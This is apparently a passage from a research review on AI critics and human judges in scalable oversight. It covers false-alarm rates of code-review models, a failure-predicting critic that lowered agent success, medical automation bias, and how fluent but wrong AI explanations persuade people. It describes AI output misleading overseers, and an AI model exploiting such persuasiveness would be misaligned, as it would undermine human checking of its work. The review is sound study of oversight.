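How likely an alarm is to be right depends heavily on the share of modules that are buggy. In RTLReviewBench, half are. Suppose a team gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a batch of 1,000 modules, of which only 50 (5%) are buggy. If it misses 2.6% of bugs, as it did in the benchmark, it will flag 49 of the buggy modules. It will also flag 108 of the 950 correct ones (11.4%), so only 49 of its 157 alarms, or about 31%, will be right. Claude Haiku 5.5 misses slightly more bugs (3.5%) but flags only 1.8% of correct modules, so about 48 of its 65 alarms, or 74%, will be right.

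The general formula uses the base rate *b*, the share of flawed work that the critic flags, *h*, and the share of correct work that it flags, *f*:

share of alarms that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 5% of modules are buggy, correct modules outnumber buggy ones by 19 to 1. Even a critic that catches every bug must flag fewer than 1 in 19 correct modules, or about 5.3%, for most of the modules it flags to be buggy. The last two columns of this table show the formula's results for six of the models.

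| | Bugs missed | Correct modules flagged | Alarms right if 50% are buggy | Alarms right if 5% are buggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 95% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 90% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 88% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 77% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 63% | 8% |

If GPT-4.1 gave its reason before its verdict, its figure in the last column would rise from 8% to 20%, but four in five of its alarms would still be wrong. The calculation assumes that a critic makes errors at the same rates on a team's own modules as on the benchmark. Haiku's 74% is imprecise because it rests on only two false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as low as 0.2%, which would make 96% of its alarms right, or as high as 6.2%, which would make 45% of them right.

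Peer review provides a real example of a low base rate. For *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 human-written reviews with the papers under review, all submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They found that 20 of the reviews, about 1.7%, contained an invented claim, meaning one that the paper contradicted or did not support. A model that Lin and colleagues had trained to detect such claims flagged all 20 but also 22.1% of the other reviews, so only 20 of its 272 flags, or 7%, were correct. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, caught 17 of the 20 and flagged only 0.3% of the other reviews, so more than four in five of its flags were correct.

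The 1.7% also shows that human critics make things up. It probably understates how often they are wrong, because it covers only claims that someone can check against the paper and leaves out poor judgments.

### Critics that accept too much

Some AI checkers have the opposite fault and accept incorrect work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rewarded in training only for correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI checkers, cites one model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of math problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But it also cites a specialized model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. ProofGrader, an AI grader described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025),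 was more balanced, scoring proofs more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%.

Even formal verification can produce false alarms. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The system rarely passed a bad proof, but it reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs and called another 4 incomplete. Lean's checking is very reliable, so these mistakes more likely came from the translation.

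Not all AI checkers tend to reject correct work, and their instructions may partly explain why some do. Mahmud's prompt, for example, warned models not to assume that code was correct just because its syntax was valid. He did not test the models without that warning.

The best recent models make few errors of either kind on these hardware modules. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its reason first, it caught every bug and rejected only 4 of the 114 correct modules. When Mahmud counted a module as buggy only if both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected it, the two models missed 4 bugs and raised one false alarm, on the module that contradicted its own specification. These results may be hard to reproduce on larger designs, since the modules were at most 134 lines long. Most modules also came from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training. On the 22 pairs that most often caused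 mistakes, the best model judged both modules correctly only 77% of the time.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

A critic that predicts failure well can still do harm if acting on its predictions disrupts good work. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in a series of steps, would fail. Given one example from a failed attempt and one from a successful attempt, the critic rated the failed one as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. Whenever the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or gave the agent a warning.

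On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. An agent based on GLM-4.7 lost at most 4 percentage points. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks at which the agents usually failed, the critic's warnings instead raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen-3-8B from 5.8% to 8.6%.

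Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic. Intervening turns a share *r* of those failures into successes, but also turns a share *d* of the successes into failures. The success rate changes by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so the critic helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, which put the threshold at 82%, and the agent was failing 89% of the time. With the same values of *r* and *d*, the success rate of an agent that succeeded at half of its tasks would have fallen by 22 percentage points.

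Nearly all the harm on HotPotQA came from interruptions at the start of tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed immediately. After one interruption, an agent would often abandon a correct answer and try something else, which triggered more warnings. With the Qwen agent, random interruptions at the same rate did about as much damage as the critic's. More detailed feedback did not reliably help. Replacing the standard warning with a written explanation raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved without a critic, and lowered the MiniMax agent's from 37% to 25%.

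The same formula applies to a human judge. Here *p* is the share of verdicts the judge would get wrong alone, *r* is the share of those wrong verdicts that critiques correct, and *d* is the share of right verdicts that critiques overturn. For a judge who is right 80% of the time alone, critiques improve accuracy only if *r* is more than four times *d*. Those values have to come from experiments with people, who may dismiss a false alarm that would mislead an agent.

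## When do people follow wrong AI advice, and when do they stop listening?

Few experiments have tested how people respond to false critiques, but many have tested how they respond to wrong recommendations or false alarms, mostly in medicine and transport. People often follow the wrong advice, but after repeated errors they can also start to ignore correct advice. These experiments are only indirect evidence about critiques, because a recommendation or an alarm usually gives just a verdict, while a critique also gives a reason.

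### Wrong prompts and misleading silence

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defines two kinds of error that automation bias causes in medicine. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A judge using an AI critic makes an error of commission by rejecting correct work because of a false alarm, and an error of omission by accepting flawed work because the critic missed the flaw.

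*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Each of 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

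| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never worked without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high, the mistake most like a critic's false alarm. Sánchez (2026) cautions in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but it does not measure how much harm such advice does in a clinic.

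Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, which did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes an earlier study in which readers of ambiguous mammograms took the lack of a computer prompt as a reason not to call the patient back. The eye-tracking study was small and used an unusually large share of AI errors, but it shows how a critic that reports no problems could make judges less accurate, since the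 readers missed cancers that they often found without the AI.

People might remain less attentive even after the AI's help ends. Sánchez cites a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who searched for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their centers introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

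### Planted errors in medical advice

Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors even when reading it is optional. In a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from GPT-4o. The others could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

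The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. They also chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1%, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the harm in those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages. The trial does not show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice.

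In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). The participants worked first unaided and then with AI recommendations. Their odds of being right were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with a wrong one, which could mean, for example, being right 76% of the time instead of 24%. Compared with working unaided, correct recommendations raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, with no clear change overall.

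We can't infer much about AI in general from that overall result, because the recommendations were unusually bad. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, give more detail about what appears to be the same experiment. The participants did not know that any of the recommendations might be wrong, but half were. That is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so the participants would have lost nothing by ignoring the recommendations.

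Two other studies compared the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, with conflicting results. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong nearly three times as often as it was right before it lowered overall accuracy.

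*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports greater harm in a study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. The participants rated how worried they were about past intensive-care patients. With the most accurate AI predictions, they distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse, even though the nurses had handled some of these cases easily on their own. A 100% drop would mean they were equally worried about emergencies and other cases, so at 120% they were more worried about patients who were not emergencies. These figures are for the best and worst AI predictions, whereas the radiography figures are averages.

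AI that is usually right can improve results even if people sometimes follow its mistakes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Some radiologists in the trial may have made the same errors as people in the smaller experiments, but the benefits outweighed them.

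### Ignoring good advice

Some experts often ignore AI advice even when it is right. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched in 82 of 569 cases (14%).

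The advice therefore corrected 57 more answers than it made wrong, out of about 5,350, raising accuracy by only one percentage point. The two percentages resemble *r* and *d* in Vasudev and colleagues' formula, except that they exclude cases where the dermatologist's first answer matched the AI's. Most of the possible benefit was lost because the dermatologists rarely changed their minds. When they did, they were no better at choosing the right cases.

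The dermatologists seem to have trusted their own judgment from the start. People can also learn to ignore a system that keeps raising false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity to avoid missing a dangerous event, and that most of the resulting alarms are false. Operators then trust the alarms less and respond to them more slowly or not at all.

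Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance from reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act while it is silent. The term "over-reliance" uses "reliance" more broadly, to cover both responses. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often the alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right. False alarms would then reduce compliance but not reliance.

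Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this idea with 32 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures, which meant working out whether its reading was within a changing range. Each completed 80 trials, half with a failure. Some students had no help, some had an aid that announced every failure without mistakes, and the rest had one of two aids that were each right 60% of the time. One of these announced all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

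| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms followed | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms followed | – | – | 35% | – |
| Silence accepted when nothing had failed | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Silence accepted when the aid had missed a failure | – | – | – | 5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students with the aid that gave false alarms were much worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. They still followed nearly all the true alarms, so they had not stopped listening to it, but they also followed about a third of the false ones. Overall, they reported a failure in about 30% of trials where nothing had failed, compared with 7% among students with the perfect aid.

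The false alarms affected reliance as well as compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid even before any alarm sounded, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. This checking was unnecessary, since their aid never missed a failure. Each group had only about eight students, but the large difference in discrimination is unlikely to be due to chance.

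Students using the aid that missed failures still caught 95% of the ones it missed, because they knew that a missing alert was weak evidence that nothing had failed. Mammogram readers, by contrast, found fewer cancers when the AI flagged nothing. The difference suggests that a missing alert is most dangerous when people expect the system to catch most problems.

A single false alarm can be enough to slow people's response to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received warnings to make way for an approaching emergency vehicle. On the third occasion, drivers whose first two warnings had been true moved over faster than drivers who had already received a false alarm. Drivers who had received two false alarms did no worse than those who had received one.

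Results differ across other driving experiments on how much the number of false alarms matters. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), drivers ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether the system was more or less reliable. The paper also cites studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms even had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

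### Why people respond differently

Expertise partly protects people against wrong advice. In the 2024 report on wound assessment, people without certified training in wound care agreed with 46% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 29% for people with it. In the radiography study, students gained 13.0 points from right advice, almost as much as participants overall, but lost 9.6 points from wrong advice, twice as much as participants overall. The more experienced participants were apparently better at telling good advice from bad.

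Experts may also follow less AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, mostly by failing to use its correct advice. Medical Economics reported in 2026 that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. By contrast, the participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw, even though they trusted them less, on average, than the right ones. A vague doubt may not be enough to make someone reject advice.

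A favorable attitude to AI has a similarly mixed effect. Participants in the wound study who found the system more useful agreed with more of its mistakes. But Kücking and colleagues found no significant effect of trust in AI on accuracy across right and wrong recommendations combined. Greater trust may make people more accurate when the system is right and less accurate when it is wrong, which would leave their average accuracy about the same when half the advice is wrong.

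Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. A busy judge has less time to check false alarms or look for flaws the critic missed. But even when Kücking and colleagues deliberately gave participants a simple task with no time limit, the participants accepted well over a third of the wrong recommendations.

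Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that people defer more to advice when it is harder to check. This could help explain why AI improves some medical tasks more than others. A doctor can look at a spot an AI has marked on a scan, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. Sánchez cites a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the physicians could not readily tell when to accept its advice. The trial did not test that explanation, and the physicians may instead have dismissed good advice or written poor prompts.

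Early experience probably matters too. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system before it made any mistakes. No comparison group saw the mistakes first, so we cannot tell how much this contributed. One early false alarm had the opposite effect on the drivers, slowing their response to a true one.

People learn from experience how far to trust a system only if they find out when it was wrong. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of cases. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to recognize. People who judge difficult AI-written work may learn even less from experience, because often nobody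 tells them whether their verdicts were right.

### When people and AI do better together

The experiments with planted errors show what can go wrong, but not how often AI help improves performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses that question by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses them in standard deviations.

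On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

In one group of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. With an equally accurate AI for detecting fake hotel reviews, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong. That would be a problem for scalable oversight, where the judge may be worse at the task than the AI.

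The type of task also made a difference. When people had to choose between fixed options, as a judge does when accepting or rejecting work, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When people had to create something, the combination did better by 0.19, though that gain could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

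These results are encouraging if a person must make the decision for legal, ethical or safety reasons, because on average people did better with the AI's help than alone. The comparison with AI alone matters when deciding whether to keep a human judge at all. Letting a critic decide by itself might sometimes be more accurate, but nobody would be checking its decisions.

The average may also underestimate what people can achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 trials and no practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer afterwards. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got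 this feedback, and slightly worse when they didn't. The difference was uncertain, and it could have had other causes, because none of the studies had tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others.

### From recommendations to critiques

Evidence about errors of commission is the hardest to apply to critiques. To check a suggested BI-RADS grade, a radiologist has to read the mammogram again. A critique can make checking much easier by pointing to a line of code and naming an input that breaks it. In Agarwaal and colleagues' study, reviewers rejected most of the reports they could check by replaying a clip. Judges who can check critiques easily may therefore follow fewer false ones than the medical experiments suggest. But when checking is hard, a plausible reason could persuade a judge who would have rejected a verdict given without one.

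Evidence about errors of omission should carry over better to critiques, because a critic that finds no flaw gives the judge no reasoning to check, just like an AI that marks nothing on a mammogram. Critiques that find flaws can also draw the judge's attention away from the rest of the work, as they did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

The cry-wolf effect is harder to predict. Unlike someone who hears only an alarm, a judge can dismiss one bad objection and still consider the next on its merits. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment could check a gauge, and they still followed most true alarms. But checking an objection to code can take an hour, rather than the seconds it takes to read a gauge. After enough false objections, a judge might reasonably decide the next one isn't worth checking.

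When errors are rare, judges could learn both to doubt a critic's objections and to stop looking closely at the work it passes. In the earlier example of 1,000 hardware modules, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's objections would be wrong, but fewer than 2 of the roughly 843 modules it passed would contain a bug. Doubting the objections would make judges miss more bugs than trusting the passes, since the critic would have flagged nearly all of the buggy modules.

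## Why can a wrong explanation persuade?

In experiments, the reasons in AI explanations often helped people recognize correct advice, but they sometimes made wrong advice more convincing too. The reasons in a critique should in principle protect a judge, because a false objection is easier to reject when the critic has to spell out the argument. But the judge still has to decide whether the argument supports its conclusion. People face the same task with an explanation, although it usually defends the AI's own answer rather than objecting to someone else's work.

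### Checking claims with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true or false. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. The workers were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, the third a ChatGPT explanation that gave a verdict with reasons, the fourth two ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite verdicts, and the fifth both the passages and the single explanation. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote its explanations from the same passages. Its single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

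| Workers' accuracy | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people with the single explanation were about as accurate as people with the passages (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance and worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently noticed nothing unusual. At these rates, the explanations would have to be right more than 35% of the time to beat no help, and more than about 70% of the time to beat the passages. Seeing arguments for both verdicts removed the harm from wrong explanations, but also more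 than half of the benefit from right ones.

Many workers said they followed an explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. An explanation can also invent a fact without contradicting itself. When ChatGPT argued for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it ranked him third in all-time wins instead of fifth. This misled some workers even though the opposing explanation, shown beside it, gave the correct rank.

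The experiment can't show how much the reasons mattered, because no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without them. People might have followed a bare "true" or "false" just as readily.

### What reasons add to an answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the effect of explanations separately from the effect of the answers themselves. In a preregistered experiment, with plans recorded before data collection, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Theta gave some answers alone and others with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, whether or not it was. ChatGPT therefore sometimes had to defend a wrong answer, much as a critic that must object to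 perfect work has to defend a false objection.

| Participants' accuracy | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without sources, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between questions, the explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9 when Theta was right and 0.7 when Theta was wrong. By a rough calculation, the drop when Theta was wrong could be due to chance.

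An explanation could do little further harm, because people already accepted 78% of Theta's wrong answers when it gave no reasons. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. A bad argument can do more harm to a judge who would have reached the right verdict alone.

When an answer was wrong, explanations also raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. Without sources, people rated the justification for wrong answers as highly as the justification for right ones, at 5.5 out of 7. A false critique could do similar harm by making a judge feel that there is nothing left to check.

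Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half (213 million of 430 million). Most people still accepted the contradictory explanations, answering correctly 30% of the time, compared with 17% for consistent wrong ones. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain some of this gap.

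Sources helped when Theta was wrong. People who opened a link on those questions were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

Another experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), tested people who had little chance of checking the answers themselves. High-school graduates saw an AI's answers to hard science and math problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. Showing the text the model had generated while working on the problem raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%.

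Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasons persuade people without informing them. But in their data, the reasons increased acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones, so even people who can't solve a problem may get some information from an argument about it. Each group had only 25 people, though, and each percentage was based on only about 100 judgments, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

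### Explanations for radiologists

Experts should make better use of explanations, because they can check each step against what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. Each other group received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: one diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

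| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step arguments was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the arguments helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's mistakes, and that listing five options made radiologists less likely to think of others. A critique that lists several possible flaws could likewise make a judge less likely to look for others.

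The comparison with the list supports the researchers' explanation, but radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the short format, which gave almost no reasons. Some of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in it. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step arguments had no significant effect. The 30% also comes from only four cases, because GPT-4 got the other 16 right.

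These radiologists seem to have been fairly good at rejecting wrong diagnoses, whether or not the diagnoses came with an argument, so detailed reasons don't always mislead experts. But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its diagnosis.

### Fluent reasons as a sign of competence

One explanation for these results is that people take a fluent explanation as a sign that its source is competent. A person who writes a detailed, well-organized argument usually knows something about the subject, but a language model can write equally well when it is wrong. Readers who can't assess the content may therefore rely on fluency, even though it is much weaker evidence of competence when a model wrote the text.

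If this is right, a polished false critique should cause more false rejections than a bare statement that the work is wrong. A longer or more confident critique should also be more persuasive, even if it adds no evidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' participants showed a similar pattern. When they found the model's reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. This doesn't show that finding the text helpful caused the mistakes, since people may have found it helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

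Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, directly tested the effect of confident wording. Each of 800 people read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured scene and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations. People reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 16% of those with no planted error.

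Adding words such as "definitely" and "obvious" lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%. Both figures appear to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, rather than worse at telling real errors from imagined ones. The added words did not make people agree more with the AI's judgment or trust it more.

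People caught two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions, so they were not responding to style alone, and fluency only partly explains why a wrong explanation persuades. Missing steps are more worrying for critiques, because a false objection can be consistent and accurate in everything it mentions yet leave out the one fact that shows the work is correct.

### The effort of checking

People may also accept a wrong explanation because checking it isn't worth the trouble. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of being right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was usually right suggested an answer. Some also saw the AI's path drawn on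 the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but following a line through it is much easier. A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than a suggestion without reasons. When the path changed color after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version.

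People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If an AI is wrong on one maze in five, someone who catches every mistake earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate than someone who accepts every suggestion, but only a fifth of a cent more at the lower rate. At the lower rate, accepting every suggestion is a reasonable way to save time, even though it guarantees some mistakes.

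This account predicts that judges will believe fewer of the false objections in a critique when the objections are easier to check or when a wrong verdict has worse consequences for the judge. The advertising reviewers who rejected most reports of mispronounced words fit this prediction. However, judges could save effort just as easily by dismissing every objection as by believing the critic.

The mazes were unusually favorable to explanations because every wrong path contained a visible mistake. A wrong argument in words may not contain such an obvious mistake, and motivation is not enough if a person lacks the knowledge to check the argument. Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment, yet participants accepted 47% to 58% of the wrong answers, depending on what they were shown.

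### Whether the reasons make checking possible

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. It matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached the answer. They compare a good explanation to a solution to a hard computational problem, which may take very long to find but is quick to check.

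The same kind of explanation can let a reader check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. Suppose an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may conclude that the film was terrible.

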